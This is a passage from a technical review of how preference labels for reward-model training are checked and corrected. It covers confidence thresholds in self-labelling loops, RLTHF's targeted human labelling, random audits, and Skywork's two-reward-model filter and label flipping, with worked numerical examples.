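The average hides losses on "Chat Hard", a category of difficult chat questions. PairRM's score there fell from 53.3 to 43.0 over the three rounds, which is below random guessing. Gemma's fell from 50.0 to 36.0 after training on the labelled seed and was 35.7 after self-labelling. Llama's rose from 40.8 to 64.0 in two rounds, then slipped to 59.2. He and colleagues explain that the ordinary chat category favours long answers while the hard one favours simple answers, and that small models struggle to learn both. A model that preferred long answers would be confident and wrong on many of the hard pairs, so no confidence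 threshold would filter them out.

### Why confidence is a weak guard

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a reward model labels 1,000 pairs with at least 90% confidence. If it is calibrated, at most about 100 of the labels are wrong. If it is right on only 75% of them, 250 are wrong, and the next model trains on those errors. A 90% threshold accepts the same 1,000 pairs in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires labels from outside the loop.

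Having people label 200 of the accepted pairs is enough to tell 75% accuracy from 90%. This check would cost $140 at Skywork's highest price of $0.70 a label. A developer would have to draw a new sample each round, because training changes both the model and the pairs that pass the threshold.

A model can be well calibrated overall and still have a bias. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 pairs are coding questions, which the model labels correctly 97% of the time, and 200 are style questions, which it labels correctly 62% of the time. It then gets 24 coding labels and 76 style labels wrong. The total of 100 errors matches the model's 90% confidence, but more than a third of the style labels are wrong. If most of these wrong labels favour the longer answer, the next model will learn a stronger preference for length.

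A confidence threshold also turns the model's probabilities into hard labels. If 85% of people prefer answer A, a calibrated model gives A a probability of 0.85, and the pair passes a threshold of 0.8. The pair is then labelled simply as a preference for A, with no record that 15% of people disagreed. Training on such labels pushes the next model towards higher confidence, so more pairs pass the threshold.

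In He and colleagues' experiment, accepted self-made labels grew from 54% of Llama's training data in round 1 to 88% in round 3, when there were about 308,000 of them. At a confidence threshold of 0.8, even a calibrated model could have got up to 62,000 of those wrong, more than the labelled seed of 43,750. The true number was probably well below that, because many labels would have had a confidence far above 0.8.

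He and colleagues checked calibration only for Gemma. After training on the seed, the model was under-confident in the middle range: it was right more often than its probabilities implied. After three rounds, its probabilities were closer to its real accuracy, especially at high confidence, and most had moved away from 0.5. This is encouraging, since a loop that only reinforced its own errors should have made calibration worse. But they don't say whether the pairs in this check were kept out of self-training, or report the accuracy of the accepted labels in each round, which they could have calculated easily because they had hidden the original labels themselves.

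*CAMEL* (2026) supports the idea that a model's confidence tracks its accuracy. It measures confidence as the gap between the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts, and finds that accuracy rises sharply with confidence and that most errors have low confidence. The result comes from pairs in the model's training data, so it may not hold as well for unfamiliar pairs. *CAMEL* also uses confidence more cautiously than a self-labelling loop does, to decide which pairs the model should re-examine before giving its final verdict.

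Systematic biases are harder to catch this way. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and LLM judges preferred answers with more structure, such as lists, in 89.5% of its comparisons. For vague or jargon-filled answers, it found rates of mismatch with human preferences, which it calls "miscalibration", above 50%. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five strong reward models and still found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, along with a preference for the styles of particular models. Both papers reduce such biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* adds training pairs in which the biased answer is marked as worse, while Fein and colleagues adjust the reward model directly using a small amount of labelled data. A few gold labels may be more useful for correcting a known bias than for enlarging the seed.

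### Learning the threshold from labelled pairs

He and colleagues set their threshold at 0.8 in advance. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, instead calculate theirs from labelled data. They also warn that SPA's repeated self-annotation may amplify errors. Their method labels single answers from existing instruction data as good or bad, so the policy doesn't have to judge its own writing.

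The method finds the reward cut-off that misclassifies the fewest chosen and rejected answers in the labelled pairs. An unlabelled answer counts as good if its reward is above the cut-off. Training relies on the labelled pairs at first and gradually gives more weight to the new labels. Lee and colleagues report that Mistral-7B trained with 1% of UltraFeedback's labels beat strong baselines trained with 10%. Their proof that a good cut-off exists assumes that the model already separates chosen from rejected answers well, and a small set of labelled pairs may not teach it to do that.

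A single cut-off can also fail because only differences between scores matter in the Bradley-Terry model. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the chosen and rejected answers score 101 and 100 for one prompt, and 1 and 0 for another. Both rankings are right, but with a cut-off of 50, both answers to the first prompt would count as good and both answers to the second as bad. PerSPL adds a penalty during training that pulls the average score of each labelled pair towards zero. If the scores were fully centred, both pairs would score 0.5 and −0.5, and a cut-off at zero would separate the chosen answers from the rejected ones.

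PerSPL predicts the preferences of individual users, each of whom has labelled only a few pairs. After every pass through the data, it calibrates the reward model by using only the labelled pairs to work out how a user's scores correspond to probabilities. It then discards unlabelled answers that fall in an uncertain middle range, and it restarts the reward model from scratch in each round. The model's own labels can affect the calibration only indirectly, through the scores. But the reward model also trains on the labelled pairs, so it will probably look more accurate on them than on new ones.

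On real users' choices between chatbot answers, PerSPL reached 81.0% accuracy for new users with 12 labelled pairs each. LoRe, a method with the same kind of reward model but no self-labelling, reached 78.4%. Results varied by more than two points between runs, so the advantage is plausible but not large. On summaries of Reddit posts, PerSPL was less than a point more accurate for new users than the next-best method.

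### Checking whether the model is consistent

Other recent methods add consistency checks or further filters. *GRAM-R²* (2025) trains a reward model that explains its choices, and calls the spread of errors from the model's own wrong labels a principal challenge. It combines a confidence threshold with a filter that removes poor explanations. *ConsistRM* (2026) makes labels by checking whether a model's current verdicts are consistent with its earlier ones, and rewards the model when its written critiques of the same pair agree in meaning. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) applies a threshold to the kind of implied preference that SPA uses, and requires the judgment to stay the same when the text is paraphrased.

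These checks can catch labels that depend on chance or on a particular phrase. Like repeated votes from one judge, they are less useful against a stable bias. A model that always prefers the longer answer will give consistent labels across rounds, and across rewordings that leave the lengths about the same.

*CREAM* (2024) tested on Llama-3 whether consistency helps a model that judges its own responses. It measured accuracy on five sets of questions with known answers, so a preference for length can't inflate the scores as it can with an LLM judge. Between the second and third versions of the model, ordinary self-labelling with implied rewards lowered accuracy on four of the five sets, though by at most 0.6 points. Accuracy rose on all five, by 0.6 to 2.5 points, when the method also took account of the consistency of the model's judgments.

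Prompting the model to judge its own answers did much worse, which fits the LLM judge's weak result in SPA's comparison. By the third version, accuracy had fallen below the starting model's on four of the five sets. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, it dropped from 86.4% to 80.2%, while the version with the consistency term reached 90.2%.

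## Sending some comparisons to people and the rest to models

A self-labelling loop trains on the pairs its model labels with high confidence and often discards the rest. A developer with some money for human labels could send those uncertain pairs to people instead. Dividing pairs between people and models is called routing, and it needs a rule that predicts which of the model's labels are wrong.

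The rule matters because human labels cost much more than synthetic ones. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put the price of a human-labelled pair at about $1.30. A synthetic pair cost $0.01 to $0.02, which covered writing the conversation and having an LLM judge vote on it 32 times. The team trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of data and on mixtures of the two. On a $13,000 budget, no mixture beat the better single source on average. Llama-3.1-8B's summaries won 52% to 56% of comparisons with a reference summary when it was trained on mixtures, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone.

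Nobody had selected the human pairs in those mixtures for their usefulness, and their prompts and answers differed from those in the synthetic pairs. The experiment is therefore evidence against adding human data indiscriminately. Banerjee and colleagues left open whether a small amount of targeted human labelling would do better.

One way to decide which comparisons go to people is to predict the result of each possible division. For *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda and colleagues collected human and AI labels for the same pairs, trained a model to predict the quality of a reward model that learned from a given mix of those labels, and searched for the mix with the highest predicted quality. This approach aims directly at a better reward model, which may not be the same as correcting the most labels, since a wrong label on a near tie may do little harm. The drawback is having to pay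 first for both kinds of label on enough pairs to train the predictor.

### How RLTHF finds likely mistakes

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for the wrong labels themselves. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, and most of the team worked at Microsoft. Skywork's search for errors started from gold labels, but RLTHF starts with none. It works as follows:

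1. An LLM such as GPT-4o labels every pair, using a description of the task and criteria for a good answer.
2. The team trains a Bradley-Terry reward model on those labels.
3. For each pair, a program subtracts the score of the rejected answer from the score of the chosen one, and sorts the pairs by the difference.
4. People label some of the pairs near the bottom of the list.
5. The team trains a new reward model on the human labels and the more trustworthy LLM labels, and returns to step 3.

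Suppose GPT-4o chose answer A, and the reward model scores A at 3.0 and B at 0.5. The difference of 2.5 means the label fits a pattern the reward model learned from many other labels. If the scores are 0.5 and 0.7 instead, the difference is −0.2, so the reward model rates B higher even though it was trained on this label. Either the pair contains no strong clue about which answer is better, or its label contradicts the pattern in most of the other labels.

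Plotted from largest to smallest, the differences form a falling curve with two sharp bends. The program treats labels above the upper bend, the "elbow", as probably right, and those below the lower bend, the "knee", as suspect. It also reverses the labels with the most extreme disagreements without human review. If the elbow is at a difference of 2.0, the program reverses every label with a difference below −2.0, and people start with the pairs next to that cut-off.

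For the next round's training data, the team repeats each human label four times so that the far more numerous LLM labels don't outweigh the human ones. It also leaves out many of the LLM labels just above the knee, and includes more of them as the reward model improves.

In each round, people label 4% of the pairs in a random quarter of the dataset, which is 1% of the whole. The final reward model then labels everything. The team tested the method on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 161,000 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and on TL;DR, 93,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The best settings used about 9,700 of the human labels for HH-RLHF (6%) and about 6,500 for TL;DR (7%).

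Reward-model accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on HH-RLHF and from 78.8% to 88.0% on TL;DR. The team also trained chat models on each set of labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each model's answers with its answers from before preference training.

| Labels used in training | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
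| RLTHF, with the same number of human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF beat full human labelling on both datasets. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to the filtering, which kept noisy pairs out of the reward model's training data.

The advantage over random selection is harder to interpret. On HH-RLHF, RLTHF's gain in accuracy was 15.9 times that of random human labels, which implies that the random labels added only about one point. But the random baseline mixed its human labels with GPT-4o's, with no repetition or filtering. In an ablation with GPT-4o mini as the first labeller, five rounds of targeted human labels without those two steps raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. Filtering without any human labels reached 75.7%. The gain clearly needs human labels combined with repetition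 and filtering, but the paper includes no test of randomly chosen human labels with the same treatment. They might have done nearly as well.

### What RLTHF counted as a human label

In these experiments, a program looked up a label from the existing dataset whenever RLTHF required a human judgment, so no annotators labelled pairs. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues considered many of the existing labels wrong and had changed them beforehand. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label that contradicted its predictions, 25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They used the revised labels as the ground truth in all the experiments.

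After this step, each "human" label in the training data matches the verdict of a reward model. RLTHF therefore showed that one reward model can learn another's verdicts from 6% or 7% of them. This is probably easier than learning from people, because a model's verdicts are more consistent. The verdicts also depended on all the original human labels, which a developer using RLTHF to save money would not have.

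Chat models trained on the revised labels had win rates of 55.7% on HH-RLHF and 60.2% on TL;DR, compared with 51.0% and 59.4% for those trained on the original labels. At least by Claude's judgment, the reversals probably removed more mistakes than they introduced.

Real annotators would make mistakes, though, and RLTHF would send them the pairs they are most likely to get wrong. It would then repeat each mistake four times in the training data. So the 6% to 7% figure is best read as an optimistic estimate of the human effort needed.

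### Dividing a budget of $1,400

To illustrate what targeting can gain, suppose a developer has 10,000 unlabelled pairs and $1,400. Having an LLM label all of them at $0.01 each leaves $1,300, enough for 1,000 human labels at $1.30 each. Spending the whole budget on human labels would cover only 1,076 pairs.

Suppose 2,000 of the LLM's 10,000 labels are wrong and people always label correctly. A reward model trained on the LLM's labels marks 2,000 pairs as doubtful, and half of those pairs are labeled wrong. The other 8,000 pairs contain the remaining 1,000 mistakes, an error rate of 12.5%.

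| How the developer uses 1,000 human labels | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs from the whole pool | 200 | 1,800 |
| Doubtful pairs only | 500 | 1,500 |
| 800 doubtful pairs and 200 random confident ones | 425 | 1,575 |

Checking only the doubtful pairs corrects two and a half times as many mistakes as checking pairs at random. But it leaves all 1,000 mistakes in the confident group, and the developer wouldn't know how many there were. The last plan corrects 75 fewer mistakes than checking only the doubtful pairs, but it also has people check some of the confident ones.

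### Mistakes that look safe

RLTHF's reward model learns from the LLM's labels, so it can reveal a wrong label only if that label conflicts with the rest. If GPT-4o usually prefers a confident wrong answer to a cautious right one, the reward model learns the same preference and gives those labels large positive reward differences. The labels then fall above the elbow, and the next round trains on them again. A second labelling model might not help, because models often make the same mistakes.

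*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) documents this failure in a collection of 400,000 labelled document images. Common programs for finding wrong labels compare each label with the prediction of a model trained on those labels. This works when mistakes are rare. In RVL-CDIP they were frequent and consistent, because nobody had specified the boundaries between categories. The model learned the mistaken convention and assigned high confidence to the wrong labels, so only human review could establish the error rate.

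As a small safeguard, RLTHF has people check some pairs from the confident end, less than 0.1% of the dataset, before the main process. If they often disagree with the LLM, the developer rewrites its instructions. On HH-RLHF this would be at most about 160 pairs, enough to reveal that the LLM has misunderstood the task but probably too few to expose a bias on one uncommon kind of question.

Agreement among several LLM judges is also an imperfect sign that a comparison can safely be left to models. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a paper on correcting grammar, four people checked 50 pairs on which three LLM judges were unanimous and 50 on which they split two to one. Where the people reached a consensus, the unanimous labels matched it 77.4% of the time and the split ones 57.9%. The 77.4% must come from only 24 of 31 pairs, so the true figure could be anywhere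 from about 60% to 89%.

Asking a judge how sure it is may work even less well. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, gave one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models descriptions of 500 three-sided dice and asked it to predict how often each side would come up. The model's confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information, but only 15 when the description was detailed and its predictions were almost perfect. Sending the low-confidence cases to an expert would have done no better than choosing cases at random. The dice test is unusual, and RLTHF uses differences in reward instead of stated confidence, but the result is a reason to be wary of routing comparisons by a judge's stated confidence.

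Lail also separates two reasons a judge may be uncertain. People may disagree about an item, or the judge may lack information about what people think. More labels help only in the second case. If half of users like a joke in a reply and half don't, one more annotator's label won't resolve the disagreement.

To test whether this distinction saves money, Lail used 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the first sentence implies or contradicts the second. Every pair started the test with zero to ten human labels, and each rule chose a tenth of the pairs for further labelling. Ranking by the judge's estimated ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, against 8.2 for ranking by total uncertainty. However, choosing the pairs with the fewest labels removed 14.3, so it isn't yet clear that the more elaborate rule is worth using.

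### A router that also checks confident labels

*CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) reserves part of the labelling budget for finding confident mistakes. The model answers each question eight times. The most common answer becomes "chosen" and the least common "rejected", and the share of runs that gave the most common answer is the confidence score. In each round, 300 pairs go to an outside labeller (the "oracle"). Some are the pairs with the lowest confidence. The others have high confidence, but their questions are far, in the model's internal representation, from questions on which the oracle has already confirmed the model's labels.

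By the fourth round with Llama-3-8B, 83% of the confident pairs chosen by distance were wrong on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 87% were wrong on MATH, a harder set. Choosing the least consistent confident pairs instead found mistakes 70% and 74% of the time, and random choice did much worse. So distance from known cases can reveal mistakes that a confidence score misses. However, the model was weak, solving only 44% of GSM8K and 14% of MATH even after training, so there were many confident mistakes to find.

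CoAct outperformed four simpler selection rules on all three datasets and with both models tested. The paper reports a lead of 4 to 8 points over the best of them, but its results show leads of 0.3 to 4.8 points. Better selection may not explain even these smaller leads. Llama scored 36.4% on GSM8K when trained only on the pairs that the oracle had labelled, compared with 39.4% for the best simpler rule. It also scored below the best simpler rule on the other two datasets. CoAct's lead came from adding the model's own confident labels and new questions modelled on those it had got right.

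This study had no human annotators either. The oracle was GPT-5, given the correct answers. Using GPT-5 without the answers gave similar results, which Xu, Parmar and colleagues take as a sign that strong LLMs can replace people. That may be reasonable for mathematics, but matters of taste have no correct answers to check against.

The paper also offers a proof that AI labels help. With N_o correct oracle labels and N_a AI labels, of which a share ε are wrong, training on the oracle labels alone leaves the policy further from the best possible one by a factor of at least

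√(1 + N_a(1 − 2ε)² / N_o)

With 300 oracle labels and 3,000 AI labels, the factor is about 2.1 if 20% of the AI labels are wrong and 1.2 if 40% are. The proof assumes that mistakes are equally likely in either direction. This assumption fails if the AI labeler consistently prefers confident wrong answers, and the developer can't detect that from the error rate ε alone.

### What a random audit adds

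A random audit can answer that question, because it selects pairs without regard to any model's confidence. In the invented case, the 200 random checks of confident labels would find about 25 mistakes. The developer could then estimate that roughly 9% to 18% of all the confident labels are wrong.

The mistakes may also follow a pattern. Suppose 1,600 of the 8,000 confident pairs are medical questions, and half of their labels are wrong. The audit would include about 40 of them and find 20 mistakes there, but only five in the other 160 pairs. The developer could add the checked medical pairs to the LLM's prompt as examples and have it relabel the remaining 1,560. If this cut the error rate on those pairs from 50% to 20%, it would remove 468 more mistakes for about $16, the price of 12 human labels. If the audit found no such pattern, the developer would have given up 75 corrections and gained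 only an estimate of the error rate.

Very small audits provide little evidence that a model's labels are accurate. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes a check of facts that an LLM had taken from clinical trial plans. Experts confirmed 35 of the 40 items with the lowest confidence and all 24 items chosen at random from the rest. The paper concludes that the resulting data is about as accurate as fully manual annotation by two experts, but a model that is wrong 11% of the time would pass all 24 random checks about once in 16 attempts.

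The number of labels to check depends mostly on how precise the estimated error rate must be. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) tests methods that let an auditor stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough. On 301,353 word labels from news text, of which 1.2% were wrong, its two methods typically stopped after 281 and 293 checks. With an error rate of 12.5%, about 170 checks give a margin of error of five percentage points, and about 1,000 give a margin of two.

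Targeted checks can't replace the random ones in this calculation. In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026), auditors reviewed a random sample of 293 records labelled by an AI agent, along with all 35 that had a low-confidence label. They used only the random sample to estimate errors in the 849 unchecked records, because including every low-confidence record would have made the agent look worse than it was. In the random sample, they added 136 labels that the agent had missed and removed 30, so the agent's main error was omitting labels.

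A random sample can also correct the training itself. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, compare human and AI labels on the same audited pairs and subtract the difference from the training loss:

corrected loss = loss on all AI labels − (loss on audited pairs with AI labels − loss on audited pairs with human labels)

For example, a policy that favours long answers might have a loss of 0.50 on the AI labels. On the audited pairs, its loss is 0.52 with AI labels and 0.60 with human ones. The corrected loss is 0.50 − (0.52 − 0.60), or 0.58, which reduces the advantage the policy gains from sharing the judge's bias. If the audited answers came from a different model, the method reweights them to match the rest.

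The researchers tested this by reversing 40% of the labels in a dataset at random, then restoring the true labels for a random 20% of the pairs. On a task of writing positive film reviews, ordinary training on the mixed labels produced a model that won 83.9% of comparisons with the starting model. The win rate was 93.3% with the corrected loss and 96.1% with training on all the true labels. Random reversals are an easier test than labels from a judge with a consistent bias, and the "true" labels on this task came from GPT-4o mini. *DeDPO* (2026) applies a similar correction to image generators and reports results that match or exceed those from training on human labels alone.

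A developer can combine targeting and auditing. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026), which is about ranking language models, gives each comparison its own probability of going to a person. The probability is higher where a human label should be more informative, but never falls below a set minimum. If a confident pair had a 2% chance of selection and a doubtful pair a 40% chance, a mistake found in the confident pair would count as 50 mistakes in the pool, and one found in the doubtful pair as 2.5. The sum of these weighted counts estimates the number of mistakes in the whole pool, and most of the money still goes to doubtful pairs.

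## How reward models selected 26 million training pairs for Skywork

In the first stage of Skywork's pipeline, people and LLM judges worked through somewhat fewer than a million pairs, leaving about 39 million unchecked. Having LLM judges label all of those would have cost too much, so in the second stage the team used two reward models to decide which existing labels to trust, and used LLM judges for only some of the pairs. People took no part in these decisions.

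The existing labels on these pairs came from language models or other automatic methods, because Liu, Zeng and colleagues had sent every human-labelled pair to the first stage. The second stage mostly accepts or rejects those labels, whereas a self-labelling model writes its own. This gives some protection against errors, because a wrong label survives only if the filter makes the same mistake. But the filter's training data also came partly from language models, so it may well repeat some of their mistakes.

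### How the two-model filter works

The pipeline can check a label against three sources. The first is the best reward model from the first stage, which was trained on silver labels. The second is the gold reward model, a separate model trained only on human-verified labels collected over all eight rounds. The third is the set of LLM judges from the first stage, again with similar gold pairs in their prompts.

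Put together, the rules seem to work as follows:

1. The best reward model scores both answers. If it gives the existing label a probability p above 0.5, the pair skips relabelling.
2. If p is 0.5 or lower, the LLM judges compare the two answers.
3. The pair stays in the training data only if the gold reward model favours the existing label and so does either the best reward model or the judges.

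A pair meets the 0.5 threshold whenever the best reward model ranks the two answers in the same order as the label, so a p of 0.51 is treated the same as 0.99.

In an invented example, someone asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. The public dataset labels a long, friendly answer that says two weeks as better than a short one that says four days. The best reward model gives this label a p of 0.58, so the pipeline doesn't send the pair to the judges. The gold reward model gives the label 0.31, and the pipeline rejects it. The table covers every case.

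| Best reward model | LLM judges | Gold reward model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the label | Not asked | Agrees | Keep |
| Disagrees | Agree | Agrees | Keep |
| Disagrees | Disagree | Agrees | Reject |
| Agrees | Not asked | Disagrees | Reject |
| Disagrees | Either | Disagrees | Reject |

Running the gold reward model before the judges would take the least compute, because any pair it rejects is discarded regardless of the judges' output.

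### Where the rules are unclear

Liu, Zeng and colleagues describe the two reward models' roles in separate paragraphs and don't explain how the roles combine. They write in one paragraph that they directly retained every pair with a p above 0.5, and in the other that they retained only pairs that the gold reward model supports. The table is based on the assumption that every pair had to meet both conditions. The paragraphs could also describe two separate ways for a pair to enter the training data, in which case the friendly rice answer would have stayed.

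The published numbers make the strict reading hard to accept. About 5 million pairs passed the check with the gold reward model without needing notes or new labels. If that check applied to everything, these would be the pairs whose labels both reward models supported. The other 20 million or so would have reached the training data through the judges, which are used only on pairs where the best reward model disagrees with the label. That model would have had to disagree with more than half of the 39 million labels, and the team would have paid for judges on all of those pairs in a stage meant to avoid that expense. On the looser reading, most of the 26 million pairs were never checked with the gold reward model.

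It is also unclear whether the judges could change a label. In the paragraph on the best reward model, the judges make the "final judgment", which suggests that their choice replaces the old label. But the paragraph on the gold reward model mentions keeping only original labels.

The paper also describes flipping (swapping "chosen" and "rejected") in different ways. In the main text, the team simply flips discarded pairs. For its experimental model, the team used flipped pairs from the 14 million discards "that agree with humans", although people had not judged those 14 million. In an appendix, the filter flips pairs "where there is disagreement", which could mean that both reward models reject the label or that only one does. It would be safest to flip a pair only when both models reject its label, and to drop pairs on which the models differ.

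### How a shared bias passes through a filter

Suppose 300 of 1,000 pairs have the wrong label. A filter that is right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to those in the labels, keeps 560 of the 700 correctly labeled pairs and 60 of the 300 mislabeled ones. About 90% of the 620 remaining pairs are correctly labeled.

If half of the wrong labels come from one bias, such as a preference for long answers, and the filter has the same bias, it accepts all 150 of those labels and 30 of the other 150 wrong ones. The filtered dataset is larger, at 740 pairs, but only 76% of its labels are correct.

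| Filter | Right labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Total | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 70% |
| Independent errors | 560 | 60 | 620 | 90% |
| Shared bias | 560 | 180 | 740 | 76% |
| Shared bias, then a second filter that rejects 120 of the 150 biased labels | 560 | 60 | 620 | 90% |

The biased filter also raises the share of wrong labels caused by the preference for length, from half at the start to 150 of the 180 that remain. A reward model's training data would then contain fewer random mistakes to dilute that preference.

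The last row is optimistic because a real second filter would make ordinary mistakes too. If it were also right on 80% of the other pairs, it would leave 484 pairs, of which 93% would be correct. If it had the same bias as the first filter, it would leave 604 pairs, of which 74% would be correct. The developer would then discard another 136 pairs and end up with slightly worse data.

The gold reward model therefore needs to reject the mistakes that the best reward model accepts. Training it only on human-verified labels is a sensible way to keep it different from the best reward model. *CLS* (2022), a paper on classifiers that learn from few labels, used two models that made training labels for each other. Their predictions gradually became more alike, although their weights stayed quite different. Skywork's gold reward model doesn't train on the best reward model's output, so it avoids this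 direct cause of agreement.

### Flipping rejected labels

Flipping a label requires more confidence that it is wrong than rejecting it does. In the example, the filter with independent errors rejects 380 pairs, of which 240 have wrong labels and 140 have right ones, so flipping them all makes 63% of them correct. The biased filter rejects 260 pairs, 120 wrong and 140 right, so only 46% are correct after flipping. Adding these back to the 740 pairs it kept gives 680 right labels in 1,000, fewer than the 700 at the start.

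When a developer keeps every pair that a filter accepts and flips every pair that it rejects, each final label is the filter's output. The original labels then have no influence, and the method becomes self-labelling. Requiring two filters to reject a label before flipping it helps a great deal if their errors are independent. Two such filters, each right 80% of the time, would both reject 220 of the 1,000 pairs, and 87% of those labels would be right after flipping.

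Earlier evidence on flipping is mixed. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that the 20% of pairs with the lowest "preference strength" harmed a reward model, and that flipping their labels improved its results on validation data. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four public datasets and generally found that removing pairs worked better than flipping their labels. Five of the methods had both a removal and a flipping version, and removal gave the higher average reward in 16 of the 20 comparisons.

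Their most successful method rejected a label when at least four of six public reward models ranked the answers the other way. The table gives the average reward of Llama-3-8B's answers after DPO training, according to a reward model that was not one of the six.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Rejected pairs removed | Rejected pairs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
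| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 of the rejected HelpSteer2 pairs and 50 of those kept. Many of the rejected pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Both answers to these prompts were generic or invented, so ranking one above the other was not useful. Some of the rejected labels had been right.

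The outside reward model makes the comparison less circular, but perhaps not by much. Yeh and Li drew their committee from the RewardBench leaderboard, where Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data. For this method, GPT-4o's comparisons of the finished models also favoured removal on all four datasets, though the difference was tiny on Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback.

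Skywork's experimental reward model, trained with flipped pairs added, got the opposite result, averaging 2.8 points more than the main one. This may be because Skywork's filter was more accurate, or because Yeh and Li trained chat models, which first learned to imitate the chosen answers. When both answers in a pair are bad, flipping them gives a chat model a different bad answer to imitate, but a reward model can still learn from which one is less bad. Liu, Zeng and colleagues call the benefit of the discarded data "purely empirical" and say they lacked the budget to examine it properly.

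### One gold set with several uses

The gold labels influence every part of the filter, because Skywork used the same set again and again.

| Use of the gold labels | Risk |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best reward model | The winning checkpoint fits this set's mistakes and quirks, so its score overstates its accuracy on new pairs |
| Finding pairs for the next round of labelling | A wrong gold label draws in more pairs like it |
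| Serving as examples for the LLM judges | The judges copy a recurring mistake into the silver labels |
| Training the gold reward model | The model learns the mistake and approves labels that contain it |
| Measuring how well other labelling methods do | Methods that share the annotators' habits look more accurate than they are |

These risks add up. Suppose again that annotators often accepted confident but wrong explanations of tax law, and that the judges repeated the mistake in silver labels. The best reward model would learn the mistake from those labels, and the team would favour the checkpoint that had learned it most thoroughly. The gold reward model would learn it directly from the annotators. When a new tax question with a wrong label reached the second stage, all three opinions would match the label.

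The team could split the gold set to remove some of this overlap. With 100,000 labels, it could train the gold reward model on 50,000, give the judges examples from another 40,000, and choose checkpoints with the last 10,000. No model would then be tested on labels it had been trained on or shown as examples, but the gold reward model would have half as much training data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues don't describe such a split. In one place they assign gold labels to validation and silver labels to training, but elsewhere they describe the training data after each round as the two sets combined.

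Splitting the set would not catch the tax mistake, because the same annotators made every part of it. Catching the mistake would require a fresh sample from different people, preferably including some who know tax law.

### How often people agreed with the filter

Liu, Zeng and colleagues checked the second stage against human judgment. They drew random samples of pairs whose labels the filter had kept or flipped, and measured how often people agreed with the resulting label. They repeated the test with two reward models from Skywork's previous series.

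| Model used as the filter | Agreement on kept pairs | Agreement on flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Older 8-billion-parameter model | 69% | 57% |
| Older 27-billion-parameter model | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Best reward model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold reward model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold reward models | 86% | 92% |

The gold reward model accounts for most of the improvement. Adding the best reward model to it improves results by 2 points on kept pairs and 4 points on flipped pairs. Combining the two older models gives no improvement, as expected of models from the same series that make many of the same mistakes.

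These figures also allow a rough estimate of how good the public labels were. People agreed with the original label on 84% of the pairs the gold reward model kept and 12% of the rest. If that model alone would keep 65% of the pairs, as the whole pipeline did, people would agree with about 59% of the original labels overall. The same calculation for the best reward model gives 58%, and random labels would get 50%. Some of the disagreement must reflect differences of taste, but labels this noisy would help to explain why the team saw almost no improvement when it added 12 million uncurated pairs to its seed data.

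Comparing each model's effect with their combined effect gives an estimate of how much their mistakes overlap. Filtering with the best reward model alone raises agreement from 59% to 78%, which multiplies the odds that people agree with a label by about 2.5. Filtering with the gold reward model alone multiplies those odds by about 3.7. If the two models erred independently, requiring approval from both would multiply the odds by 2.5 × 3.7, and people would agree with about 93% of the kept labels. They agreed with 86%, which suggests a good deal of overlap, though ordinary disagreement among people also lowers the figure.

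The 92% for flipped pairs is surprisingly high. When most of the original labels are right, a filter should be less reliable on the labels it flips than on those it keeps, as in the worked example. The figure is also well above the rates at which people matched the gold labels without LLM tools, which were 81% for objective labels and 76% for subjective ones. The flipped pairs may have been unusually clear cases. The annotators may also have followed the same guidelines and used the same assistants that shaped the gold set, or they may have known the filter's decisions.

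Liu, Zeng and colleagues give no information that would distinguish between these explanations. They don't report who the annotators were, whether the same people had made the gold labels, or whether they could see the filter's decision, and they don't give the sample sizes. With 100 kept pairs, the 86% would have a margin of error of about 7 points. The team would have needed about 5,000 pairs in each sample to reliably distinguish 86% from the gold reward model's 84%. A few hundred would be enough to show convincingly that Skywork's filters did better than the older models, because that difference is larger.

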